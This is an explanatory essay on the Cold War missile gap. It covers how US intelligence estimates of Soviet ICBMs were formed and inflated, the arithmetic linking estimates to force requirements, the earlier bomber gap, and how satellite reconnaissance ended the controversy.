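# The missile gap and worst-case intelligence estimates as drivers of force requirements

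## What was the missile gap, and how does an estimate become a requirement?

The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based nuclear missiles able to reach the other superpower's homeland. Many Americans believed in the gap between 1957 and 1961, but it turned out not to exist. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made the August announcement hard to doubt.

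The fear that followed was mainly for American bombers. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force responsible for nuclear retaliation, had 43 wings of bombers and reconnaissance aircraft in mid-1959, according to a status report that the State Department later published. They flew from several dozen known airfields. A missile attack on those airfields might give almost no warning, whereas a bomber attack would give some. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used, and retaliation is the reply with whatever survives. The United States relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent a war, so a Soviet force capable of a first strike would have removed the main deterrent to a Soviet attack. On 7 November 1957 a committee of outside experts, the Security Resources Panel (1957), usually called the Gaither committee after its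 first head, warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 SAC might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet ICBMs.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign, but it disappeared from American intelligence estimates within a year of his election. American intelligence agencies record their agreed judgments in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), with dissents in footnotes. The NIE of 21 September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department edition), used evidence from satellite photographs to lower the estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers able to fire on the United States. Even that was probably too high. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird, reprints later findings that the Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961. *The Missile Gap Myth and Its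 Progeny*, by the former Senate intelligence staffer Greg Thielmann for the Arms Control Association, points out that the United States never had fewer deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

### Four numbers

Many informed people were wrong about which side had more missiles, partly because they were comparing plans and projections rather than existing forces. The CIA's short account, *What was the Missile Gap?*, describes a comparison between the ICBMs that the United States had scheduled and those that analysts thought the Soviet Union might come to have. Thielmann calls this comparison "apples and oranges".

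The missile gap debate involved at least four numbers. The first is how many missiles a rival has deployed now. The second, a capability estimate, is how many it could have by some future date if it tried. The third, a probable estimate, is how many it will probably have by that date, which requires a judgment about what the rival wants as well as what its factories can do. The fourth, the force requirement, is how many weapons a country needs for itself. This is not a fact about the rival, though it may depend on several such facts.

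The Soviet Union had four ICBMs deployed in mid-1961. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), the most important NIE of the controversy, had estimated that it would probably have 140 to 200 on launchers by then. The NIE also considered a force of 480, but concluded that the Soviet Union could reach it only with a crash program, of which the agencies saw no sign. A speaker in 1960 could therefore cite 140 or 480 for the same date, depending on whether he meant the probable force or the one a crash program could produce. He could also have said that the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles at the time.

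Even a single program yields several totals. At the low end of the probable range, the agencies estimated that by mid-1961 Soviet factories would have produced 230 missiles, operational units would have 175 of these, and 140 would be on launchers. Only the missiles on launchers count for a first strike, because the whole attack has to leave in one salvo before the bombers can take off.

The distinction between "could" and "will probably" became a public quarrel in January 1960. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones were an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably do. The new figures were lower, and Gates said there was no gap. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who was chairing the Senate hearings, wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. His question was reasonable, because a lower estimate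 does not inspire confidence if it comes from a new definition, even a better one. Bird and Bird reprint an account of the session in which Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, explained repeatedly that the estimate rested on new evidence as well as a new yardstick.

The United States could not work out how many missiles to build from the three Soviet numbers alone. A country with 100 missiles that nobody can find may be safer than a country with 500 parked in the open, whatever the other side has. Yet people often went straight from the rival's total to their own. The Security Resources Panel recommended raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 "to match" the early ICBM capability it expected Russia to have. Deriving a requirement, rather than copying it from an estimate as the panel did, takes some arithmetic.

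### The arithmetic

Suppose a planner wants a certain number of weapons to arrive on their targets after the enemy has struck first. Some of the force will not survive the attack. Of the weapons that survive, some will fail on the launcher or in flight, and of those that work, some may fall to the enemy's defenses. Working backwards:

weapons needed = weapons that must arrive ÷ (survival fraction × reliability × share that penetrates defenses)

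The survival fraction is the share of the force still usable after the first strike. In an example with invented figures, 400 weapons must arrive, reliability is 0.8, and there are no defenses, so every working weapon gets through.

| Survival fraction | Calculation | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) | about 556 |
| 0.5 | 400 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 400 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) | 5,000 |

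The survival fraction is in the denominator, so the number of weapons needed rises faster and faster as survival falls. Lowering the estimate from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 69 weapons, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 2,500, or 36 times as many. People who feared for SAC thought the United States might soon be at the low end of this scale.

Planners also need extra missiles to allow for failures. In a targeting paper of about 1964, now at the National Security Archive, American planners assigned six targets to each flight of ten missiles, or 1.67 missiles in the inventory for every reliable one aimed at a target. For the Soviet ICBM of mid-1961, the agencies assumed that 75 percent of missiles would be in working order at any given time, that 85 percent of those would leave the launcher, and that 62 to 80 percent of those launched would fly properly. At those rates, it takes between two and two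 and a half missiles in the inventory for one to arrive.

The number of weapons that must arrive depends on the list of targets and on how sure the planner wants to be of destroying each. If every weapon has an independent chance *k* of destroying its target, then *n* weapons destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ. To reach an assurance *a*, the planner needs *n* = log(1 − *a*) ÷ log(1 − *k*). A planner who becomes more cautious can therefore triple the requirement without learning anything new about the enemy. Moving from 50 to 90 percent assurance multiplies the weapons needed by about 3.3, and moving from 70 to 90 percent nearly doubles them, whatever the value of *k*. The CIA and its partner agencies found the same proportions when they calculated Soviet requirements in an annex to the 1960 estimate: Soviet planners would need half as many missiles for 70 percent assurance as for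 90 percent, and a third as many for 50 percent.

Uncertainty about missile performance has an effect of similar size. The annex estimates how many missiles the Soviet Union would have needed on launchers in mid-1961 to be 90 percent sure of severely damaging each fixed base of the American retaliatory force, including the few missile sites with concrete protection. It would have needed 480 with the best missile consistent with the evidence and 1,340 with the worst. The two cases differed only in flight reliability and accuracy (half the missiles would land within 2.2 nautical miles of the aiming point in the best case and within 3.7 in the worst).

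The choice of targets matters more than either. The same analysts estimated that Soviet planners would need no more than 50 missiles to have a 70 percent chance of detonating one over each of the 25 largest American urban areas, which held about 35 percent of the population. The standard for the military bases was higher, at 90 percent, but that explains only a small part of the difference in the number of missiles. Cities are few, soft, and immobile. Any claim that a country "needs" a certain number of missiles therefore depends on a decision about what the missiles are for, which may be unstated.

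### How enemy missiles raise the total

A higher estimate of the enemy's missiles raises the force requirement in two ways. More enemy missiles can destroy more of one's own force, which lowers the survival fraction. They are also additional targets that one may want to hit, which raises the number of weapons that must arrive.

The agencies' figures for mid-1961 show how much the estimate of Soviet missiles can change the expected survival rate. They calculated that 140 Soviet missiles of the best type would give 85 percent assurance of severe damage to SAC's operational air bases, and that 200 would give 95 percent. If these figures are read as shares of bases, 15 percent survive the smaller force and 5 percent survive the larger. In the illustrative sum above, that difference raises the requirement from about 3,300 weapons to 10,000. Sixty additional Soviet missiles, the full width of the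 agencies' probable range, therefore triple the American requirement. The Soviet Union actually had four launchers. If each had fired one missile and wrecked one base, 59 of the 63 bases on the agencies' list for 1961 would have survived, and the requirement would have been about 534 weapons.

The figure of 10,000 should not be read as a number to buy. The agencies themselves insisted that hitting a base would not necessarily destroy the force that uses it, since some bombers would be in the air and the attack would depend on surprise and very exact timing. By the formula, raising survival from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the requirement, so when survival is very low, buying more of the same vulnerable weapon is about the worst remedy available. A frightening estimate is therefore a reason to reduce vulnerability, and only sometimes a reason to build a larger force. The Security Resources Panel understood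 this. Alongside its 600 missiles, it asked for bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, their dispersal to many more airfields, blast shelters for them, and faster work on the Polaris submarine, whose missiles would be hard to find.

Enemy missiles also raise the total by lengthening the target list. In a memorandum of the 1960s, also at the National Security Archive, Pentagon officials explained that offensive weapons can limit damage to one's own country by striking enemy missiles and bombers at their bases, if they arrive before the enemy launches. On that view, every new Soviet launcher is a new aiming point. In the targeting paper of about 1964, for example, planners added confirmed missile sites, and then sites where construction had reportedly begun, to a list of bomber bases, other airfields and control centers.

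Suppose a revised estimate contains 100 more enemy launchers, and the planner wants two weapons to arrive on each. In the illustrative calculation, the number of weapons that must arrive rises from 400 to 600. If survival stays at 0.9, the number required rises from 556 to about 833. If the same 100 launchers also reduce survival to 0.5, it rises to 1,500. Because the two effects multiply, together they increase the requirement by more than the sum of their separate effects.

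The target list is the more optional of the two, because a government that means only to retaliate against cities has no reason to lengthen its list when the enemy builds launchers. Aiming at launchers in retaliation could be useful, even though the missiles may already have been fired. An enemy might hold some back, and in the September 1961 estimate the agencies thought that Soviet launchers could probably fire a second salvo some hours after the first. But the case for aiming at launchers is strongest if one's own weapons arrive before the enemy has fired, and a rival who notices a force built to do that will find it hard to tell from one built for a first strike.

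The number of missiles the Soviet Union needed depended in turn on the number of American targets. *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower* showed the points that Soviet planners would have to attack growing from about 40 to about 140 as the United States added bomber bases, missile bases and air defense centers. The 1960 estimate also took account of American plans to increase the number of hardened missile sites, those built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, from none in 1960 to 90 in 1963. Because of this increase, a Soviet planner who wanted 90 percent assurance against all the targets would need 1,630 missiles on launchers in mid-1963, up from 480 in mid-1961, even with the best missile and despite its improvement over those two years.

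The CIA and the other agencies did these calculations to help estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Most of them did not think Soviet leaders would aim for the largest figures, which would have strained other programs and provoked American countermeasures. But the head of Air Force intelligence believed the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, and he expected 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, while the majority expected 350 to 450. An analyst who believes a rival has that aim must raise his estimate of the rival's force whenever his own side protects its missiles better, and the higher estimate then becomes a reason for his own side to build more.

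## Why were the estimates of Soviet missiles so high?

American analysts had already overestimated Soviet strategic forces once. In the mid-1950s they expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of bombers able to reach the United States, but it built far fewer. They began estimating Soviet missile numbers as the bomber forecast was proving wrong, and they reused some of its reasoning.

### The bomber gap

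On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at the Soviet Aviation Day display in Moscow counted 28 jet bombers of a new type, which the Americans called the Bison. Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviets must have about twice as many Bisons as they had flown that day, and so must be building them much faster than anyone had thought. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes this in a chapter of *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that Bird and Bird reprint. According to many later accounts, the first ten bombers circled out of sight and flew past again, but Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.

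The count seemed to confirm a calculation of how many Bisons the Soviets could build. All the Bisons came from the Fili plant in Moscow. The Germans had photographed the plant from the air during the Second World War, so analysts could measure its floor space and estimate how many aircraft an efficient manager could build there. They then applied a learning curve, a rule of thumb from American aircraft makers. In its usual form, the labor needed for each aircraft falls by a fixed share, often about a fifth, each time the total built doubles. Finally, they assumed that the plant worked two shifts and that the Soviets would open a second plant when the first reached its peak. Two plants on two shifts can build roughly four times as many aircraft as one plant on one shift, but nobody had seen a second plant. In the 1956 NIE, the agencies predicted that in four or five years the Soviet Union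 could have 500 bombers with the range to attack the United States. At one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons.

A factory's floor space limits how much it can make. To turn that limit into a forecast, the analysts had to assume that the Soviet government wanted the factory to produce as much as it could. They thought this was reasonable because American targeting studies had shown that the Soviets would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to strike all the bases and cities the analysts thought were Soviet targets. According to Kaplan, this belief about Soviet aims made the production figures seem right to the analysts, who gave little weight to contrary evidence.

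Economists at the CIA found the mistake. Edward Proctor's staff was only supposed to estimate what the Soviet Union spent on its forces, but that work gave them access to the bomber data, and they knew how to read factory markings. The Air Force's estimate depended on the plant building Bisons in batches of ten. In the attachés' photographs, however, the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. A separate marking showed when the plant had made each aircraft. About as much time passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, which left no time to build numbers 25 to 29. The plant was building Bisons in batches of five, and its output was about half what the agencies had assumed.

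Air Force analysts answered that the sample was too small, but a rough calculation suggests that even ten sightings would have been informative. If the batches really were of ten and the photographs caught aircraft at random, half of the aircraft sighted should have had numbers ending in 5 or more. The chance of seeing none in ten sightings would be about one in a thousand.

The dispute was still deadlocked when the Soviets launched Sputnik. The agencies then dropped the large bomber forecast, but according to Kaplan, the economists won only because Sputnik let everyone keep believing that the Soviets wanted a large force aimed at the United States, which they would now build out of missiles. There was some basis for this view. By mid-1959 the Soviet Union had built only about 115 Bisons and 60 of another heavy bomber, the Bear. In their February 1960 estimate, the CIA and its partner agencies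 attributed the low numbers to disappointing aircraft, better American air defenses, and growing Soviet confidence in the ICBM.

The bomber forecast had failed because of its method, and the same people were about to use that method again. President Eisenhower was one of the few to notice. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, he had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reviewed the old estimates and found that the second bomber plant they assumed had never existed, so Eisenhower felt safe resisting the new alarm.

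### Five hundred missiles

Kaplan claims that the Air Force reused its earlier estimate of Soviet bombers for missiles. In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 1957, he writes, the agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash program. The earlier bomber estimate was also 500, for about the same date. During 1958 the Air Force used photographs from the U-2 spy plane to estimate the floor space of missile factories, applied a learning curve, added extra plants, and arrived at much the same figure.

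The agencies explained the figure a month later in CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They had defined a "substantial" capability as 500 ICBMs, a number they said they had chosen "arbitrarily", and they had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned to build that many. They estimated that production would start at the six or seven missiles a month needed for development and take 10 to 14 months to reach 40 a month. Factories might have to make more than 700 missiles to supply the launching sites with 500, since the rest would be used for training, testing and spares. The whole system would cost between 2.2 and 3.5 billion dollars, depending mainly on how well the sites could withstand an attack, and the agencies thought this was well within Soviet means. They concluded that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 100 one year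 later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

This neither proves nor refutes Kaplan's claim. The estimators may have chosen 500 because it was familiar, or because it is a round number. Kaplan took most of the bomber story from interviews, and the link between the bomber and missile estimates is plausible but hard to document.

The evidence better supports his claim that American analysts inferred what the Soviets wanted from what they would need to carry out the strategy Americans attributed to them. By February 1960 the analysts were doing this openly, and the results helped to set the forecast. They calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging the bomber bases, command posts and unprotected missile sites. The answer was 225 if the missile performed as well as the evidence allowed, and 470 if it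 performed as badly as the evidence allowed. The agencies settled on a probable force of 140 to 200, a little below the lower figure. They admitted that they had no direct intelligence on Soviet plans for the force.

The evidence about the missile itself was hardly better when the figure of 500 first appeared. By December 1957 the Soviets had launched four large rockets from their new test range at Tyura Tam in Kazakhstan, two of which carried satellites. The intelligence deputy of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed services, thought that the other two had mainly been rehearsals for the satellite launches and that the test program for an ICBM had not yet begun.

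Sources differ even on when the Soviets were forecast to have 500 missiles. Two to three years after the first ten would be mid-1960 to mid-1962, and CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a briefing note on the estimate, gives those dates. Howard Stoertz, who had helped with the estimates at the time, gave mid-1960 to mid-1961 in a 1968 review that the CIA filed as *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He seems to have left out the third year. In the August 1958 NIE, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (State Department edition), the agencies moved the forecast for the first ten missiles to 1959 and for the 500 to 1961, or 1962 at the latest.

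### From "could" to "probably will"

In a footnote to the August 1958 estimate, the agencies warned that 100 and 500 missiles were arbitrary figures, meant to roughly indicate Soviet capacity, not to estimate what the Soviets would probably have. Few people outside the agencies saw the footnote. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified to Congress that the Soviet Union "could" soon have three missiles for every American one. The word "could" was accurate but easy to miss.

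The estimates began to change because the Soviets were testing so little. In December 1957 the agencies had expected the test program to build up to three or four flights a month, but by the summer of 1958 they had detected only six flights. Convair, which built the American Atlas missile, had found that a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, who worked there, reasoned that a country that had made only six could not have 100 missiles in service a year or two later, and concluded that the CIA was missing tests. An interagency committee searched for undetected tests and found none, which suggested that the forecast might be wrong.

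The CIA was slow to accept this. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history Parkinson and Potter wrote inside the agency in the early 1970s, describes a panel of missile engineers, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, that the CIA consulted every year or so. In November 1958 the panel expected the Soviets to have made 30 to 40 test flights by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, the count was 25. The members judged the pace "deliberate", which ruled out a crash program, but they still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

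The slow pace of testing was the main new evidence behind the "yardstick" that Gates and Dulles defended before Congress in January 1960. In the following month's NIE, the agencies gave a probable estimate of the Soviet ICBM force for the first time, and made missiles on launchers their main measure. Much of the drop from the 500 missiles forecast in 1957 to the new 140 to 200 came from this change of measure. The agencies had assumed that the 500 missiles would be at 50 sites with five launchers each, so only 250 could be on launchers at once and the rest would be in storage. If mid-1961 is taken as the middle of the earlier range of dates, the forecast for that date fell from 250 launchers to between 140 and 200, a drop of 20 to 44 percent.

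Six months later the agencies could not agree on a range. The NIE of August 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* (State Department edition), set out three illustrative Soviet programs, which would produce 200, 400 and 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose the program with 200 launchers, Dulles the one with 400, and the Air Force the one with 700. The State Department and the Joint Staff placed themselves between Dulles and the Air Force. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the agencies' figures for mid-1961. The last row of the table shows how many launchers the CIA later found the Soviets had, according to Parkinson and Potter.

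| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, agreed range | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force dissent | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | – | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | – | 50 | – | 200 |
| Later count of launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

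Sources differ slightly on the numbers and dates. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, counts only two Soviet ICBMs deployed at the end of 1960, while the CIA counts four launchers in the middle of that year. Kaplan attributes the Army and Navy's low figures to the February estimate, but the CIA text of that estimate shows the two services merely expecting a force toward the low end of 140 to 200. They broke from the others only in August.

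The agreed range for mid-1961, 140 to 200, was still 35 to 50 times the later count, and even the Army and Navy estimate was twelve times too high. The habit of estimating what the Soviets could do helps explain the alarm of 1958 and 1959. But the agreed range was a considered judgment of what they probably would do, so its error had another cause.

### The missile the Soviets did not want

The ICBM the Soviets had been testing, which the Americans called the SS-6, worked well as a rocket but was impractical as a weapon. It burned supercooled propellants that crews could not leave in its tanks for long, and it needed an enormous amount of ground equipment. The Soviets deployed it at only one operational location and waited for smaller missiles with storable fuel. According to the CIA's 1968 review, analysts eventually concluded that the Soviets had made this decision sometime in 1958, well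 before the agencies estimated that there would be 140 to 200 missiles on launchers.

Parkinson and Potter consider the failure to foresee this decision the major flaw in the February 1960 estimate. They add that the analysts were relying on the strongest evidence they had, the continued testing of the SS-6. It was reasonable to infer from these tests that the Soviets would deploy the missile, since governments that flight-test a missile two dozen times usually intend to put it into service, and the United States was deploying its own first-generation ICBM, the Atlas. But the SS-6 was also the main booster of the Soviet space program, and would have been worth perfecting even if the Soviets had never deployed it as a weapon.

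The analysts had a hint that the missile would be hard to deploy. In August 1958 they had some evidence that it might carry a payload of 5,000 pounds instead of 2,000. They noted that a missile that large would cause serious supply and operating problems, and they took this as a reason to think the payload was the smaller one. By February 1960 they had accepted a warhead of 6,000 pounds, and Hyland's panel had correctly estimated the missile's weight at about 500,000 pounds. The problems they had foreseen were therefore real, and might have made them wonder whether the Soviets would want many such missiles. Instead they suggested that the missile could travel by rail and fire from "little more than a concrete slab" beside the track.

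The SS-6 also explains why the forecasts for mid-1963 were better than those for mid-1961. By mid-1963 the Soviets were deploying the newer missiles, and the agreed range was only four or five times too high.

### Missing evidence

The inference from missile testing to deployment lasted so long only because nobody could check it. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and until 1961 the CIA had no agent with access to the missile program. U-2 pilots had photographed only part of the country, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyura Tam. It rated none of the others as probable, four as possible, and most of the rest as doubtful or worse.

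How much a fruitless search should lower an estimate depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the Soviet program is large. If there was only a 20 percent chance of finding signs of a large program, then finding none lowers the probability of one from 50 to 44 percent. If the chance of finding signs was 90 percent, the probability drops to 9 percent. (The percentages are invented.)

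Most of the agencies acted as though they were in the first position, because the U-2 had not yet photographed large areas. By Stoertz's account, they refused to conclude from the lack of firm evidence that no missiles were in the field. But there were other ways to notice a large program besides photographs.

Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require many factories and as many as 500,000 construction workers. It was hard to see how the Soviets could have hidden them all. This suggested that the Soviets were not building such a large force, a conclusion that Army analysts accepted but Inlow's colleagues resisted. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the head of Army intelligence argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

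Sherman Kent, who headed the board that drafted the NIEs, wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred not to give a number because the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary. But he considered the ICBM too important a threat for that, and so "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, filled gaps in the evidence with exaggerated claims. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power, according to Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association.

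CIA analysts partly believed him. In a June 1959 paper, Proctor and Inlow accepted mass production as a fact. They had some reason to, since the Soviets had told the truth when they announced an ICBM test in August 1957, and analysts had observed that year that such statements were usually based on real achievements. In August 1960 most of the agencies still thought series production had probably begun in early 1959, though they had no direct evidence of its rate. The Army saw no sign that the Soviets had built more missiles than their tests required.

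Khrushchev's boast cannot have caused the high estimates, however, because the agencies had already estimated 500 missiles more than a year before it. Their figures fell in the year after the boast, so at most it slowed the decline.

### Whose interests, and whose assumptions?

The Air Force had an interest in a high estimate. A large Soviet missile force would threaten its bombers and provide targets for its own missiles, and both were arguments for a larger Strategic Air Command (SAC). SAC's intelligence officers went further than the rest of the Air Force and gave briefings on Soviet missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had as much to gain from a low estimate.

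These interests also affected which estimates reached outside analysts. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors, so the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute, got its figures only from the Air Force. To be careful, RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles, but according to Kaplan, they did not know that some agencies expected 50.

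Service interests closely fit the spread of the estimates for mid-1963, which ran from 200 to 700, but they explain much less about why the estimates were high overall. In February 1960 the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was 185, inside the range that every agency accepted. The CIA and the State Department had no missiles to buy, yet the CIA expected 150 and the State Department more. The Army and Navy, which wanted a low number, still expected 50 when the actual number was four. All of them assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers.

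The Army and Navy's greater accuracy doesn't by itself prove better judgment either, because an agency that always guesses low will be right whenever the true number is low. The head of naval intelligence, for example, had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. But the Army's argument about negative evidence was sound whatever its motive, and the other agencies could have adopted it.

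The estimators lowered their figures slowly, partly because of where they had started. Stoertz recalled that they meant to come down from the early figures by fairly gradual steps. This is sensible if the first figure rests on evidence, but the figure of 500 was arbitrary. Later forecasts could also stay much the same after the agencies dropped one of the reasons for them. In August 1960 most of the agencies decided that calculations of what the Soviets needed varied too much to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals. Six months earlier those calculations had helped to produce a forecast of 350 to 450 missiles for mid-1963. Without them, the CIA's forecast was 400.

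British analysts came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs, although they worked from very similar evidence, some of it probably identical. Secrecy and Khrushchev's boasts cannot account for the difference, because both countries faced them. Service interests are also an unlikely explanation, because the CIA and the State Department, like Britain, had no ICBM force whose budget depended on the answer. More likely, the British began with different assumptions about what the Soviets would build. They were not better analysts in general, and for most of the period they did rather poorly with medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kind that threatened Britain.

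## How did the missile gap disappear?

To correct their estimates, American analysts had to show that the Soviets did not have a large missile force. This was harder than proving that a missile base existed, which took only one clear photograph, because a photograph of empty forest ruled out a base only in the area it showed. Bird and Bird argue that only full coverage of every potential launch site would have proved that there was no large force. Until then, anyone who believed in one could claim that it was somewhere not yet photographed. According to the space historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force analysts and generals did this.

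The intelligence agencies dropped the missile gap from their estimates in September 1961, although they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where missiles were likely to be. By then they knew enough about the missile and what they were looking for that they did not need to cover the rest.

The slow pace of Soviet testing had persuaded Hyland's panel of missile engineers in August 1959 that there was no crash program, but tests are weak evidence of what a country has deployed. The panel expected about ten ICBMs in the short term and thought they would be at Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia, where construction resembled that at the Tyura Tam test range. The Soviets abandoned the work at Polyarnyy Ural that same year. In an annex to the NIE of June 1961, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies still found the tests consistent with three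 possibilities: the Soviets might have deployed almost nothing before 1961, might have been deploying missiles steadily since early 1960, or might have deployed a few early missiles and only now be starting on the rest.

### What a missile base would look like

To judge whether their search would have found an SS-6 base, analysts had to work out what one would need. The CIA annex describes a missile about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, which crews could probably move over long distances only by rail. Every site would need a rail spur, buildings for assembling and checking the missile, and storage for at least five large rail tank cars of propellant per missile. The launchers were probably built in pairs several miles apart, with four or six launchers to a complex, so a single complex could cover many square miles. Building one would take 18 to 24 months and occupy hundreds of men for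 much of that time. Inlow's figure of up to 500,000 construction workers for 500 missiles came from applying the same kind of reasoning to the whole program.

The need for railways narrowed the search, but the missile's increasing range widened it again. The early SS-6 had a range of about 5,000 nautical miles and could cover most of the United States only from the northwestern Soviet Union or the Soviet Far East. In 1960 the Soviets tested a version with a lighter nosecone that flew 7,000 nautical miles. This version could reach any American target from almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, and the best region for basing it included much of the country between Moscow and Lake Baikal.

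Analysts often needed one or two years from the start of a Soviet building program to learn how large it was, judging by airfields and air defense sites. An ICBM complex took about as long to build, so they could hope to notice a big missile program at around the time its first bases became usable.

The agencies looked for missile personnel as well as buildings. They had discovered a system of masking addresses that the Soviets used in personal telegrams to conceal where these personnel were serving, but only a few of the addresses seemed to have any connection with ICBMs. The agencies' list of suspected launch sites had grown only slightly since the spring of 1960, to about 100. By June 1961 they thought that most of these sites probably had no ICBMs. They kept about a dozen under study and had still confirmed none outside the test range.

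### From the U-2 to Corona

The U-2 was very good at photographing places the CIA already wanted to see, but each flight covered only a strip of a very large country and risked an international incident. On 5 August 1957, a pilot searching along a railway in Kazakhstan photographed the Tyura Tam range in the distance, three weeks before the Soviets announced their ICBM test. Another pilot flew directly over the range on 28 August.

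On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended. His main targets included Tyura Tam and two suspected ICBM complexes, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter, in the CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint, believe that the photographs would have identified launch facilities at both complexes. The photographs might also have linked Yur'ya to a second type of ICBM, which would have cast doubt on the assumption that the Soviets meant to deploy the SS-6 widely. Getting that evidence in another way took more than a year. If Powers had completed his flight, the controversy might have ended before the presidential election.

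In 1960 the CIA put about 30 analysts into a special task force, led by Edward Proctor with Inlow as his deputy. That October, after six months, Proctor reported that the task force had made no major breakthrough and could not yet expect one. The means of making one already existed, but he had not yet seen any missiles with it.

Corona was a secret program of photographic satellites that the government passed off as a scientific project called Discoverer. Each satellite sent its film back in a capsule, which an aircraft caught as it came down by parachute. After a long series of failures, a satellite launched on 18 August 1960 returned 20 pounds of film. The film provided more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

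The first Corona cameras covered wide areas but in little detail. They could distinguish objects roughly 25 to 40 feet across, so an analyst could not have picked out a truck. This mattered less in the search for ICBM complexes, because they were enormous. The one at Yur'ya turned out to have four pairs of launchers, each pair three or four nautical miles from the next. Plesetsk had what looked like housing for 5,000 to 15,000 people. Analysts could find such places on coarse film if the film covered enough ground.

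Recognizing what they had found was harder, but earlier work on the test range helped. Photographs had shown that in 1959 the Soviets began building a pair of simplified launch pads, which analysts called Area C, at Tyura Tam. Analysts could therefore identify similar pairs of pads when they appeared in the forests hundreds of miles away.

The August film contained no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. The next successful satellite, launched on 10 December, photographed Plesetsk, but not well enough to determine what was there. The first photographs that clearly showed ICBM complexes under construction came in June and July 1961.

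### A disaster and a spy

Meanwhile analysts were learning that the Soviets had a new type of ICBM, and that one had blown up at its launch site. On 25 October 1960 Moscow radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, head of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash the day before. The CIA's task force noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to Tyura Tam from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, followed by three months without a test. Clandestine sources later reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people.

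The new missile was the SS-7, one of the smaller missiles with storable fuel that the Soviets were waiting for. Analysts worked this out slowly. In June 1961 they knew that only six of the ten ICBMs fired in the first four months of the year had reached the target area, compared with a success rate of about 80 percent before. They suspected redesigned parts or inexperienced crews, and mentioned a new missile only as a possibility.

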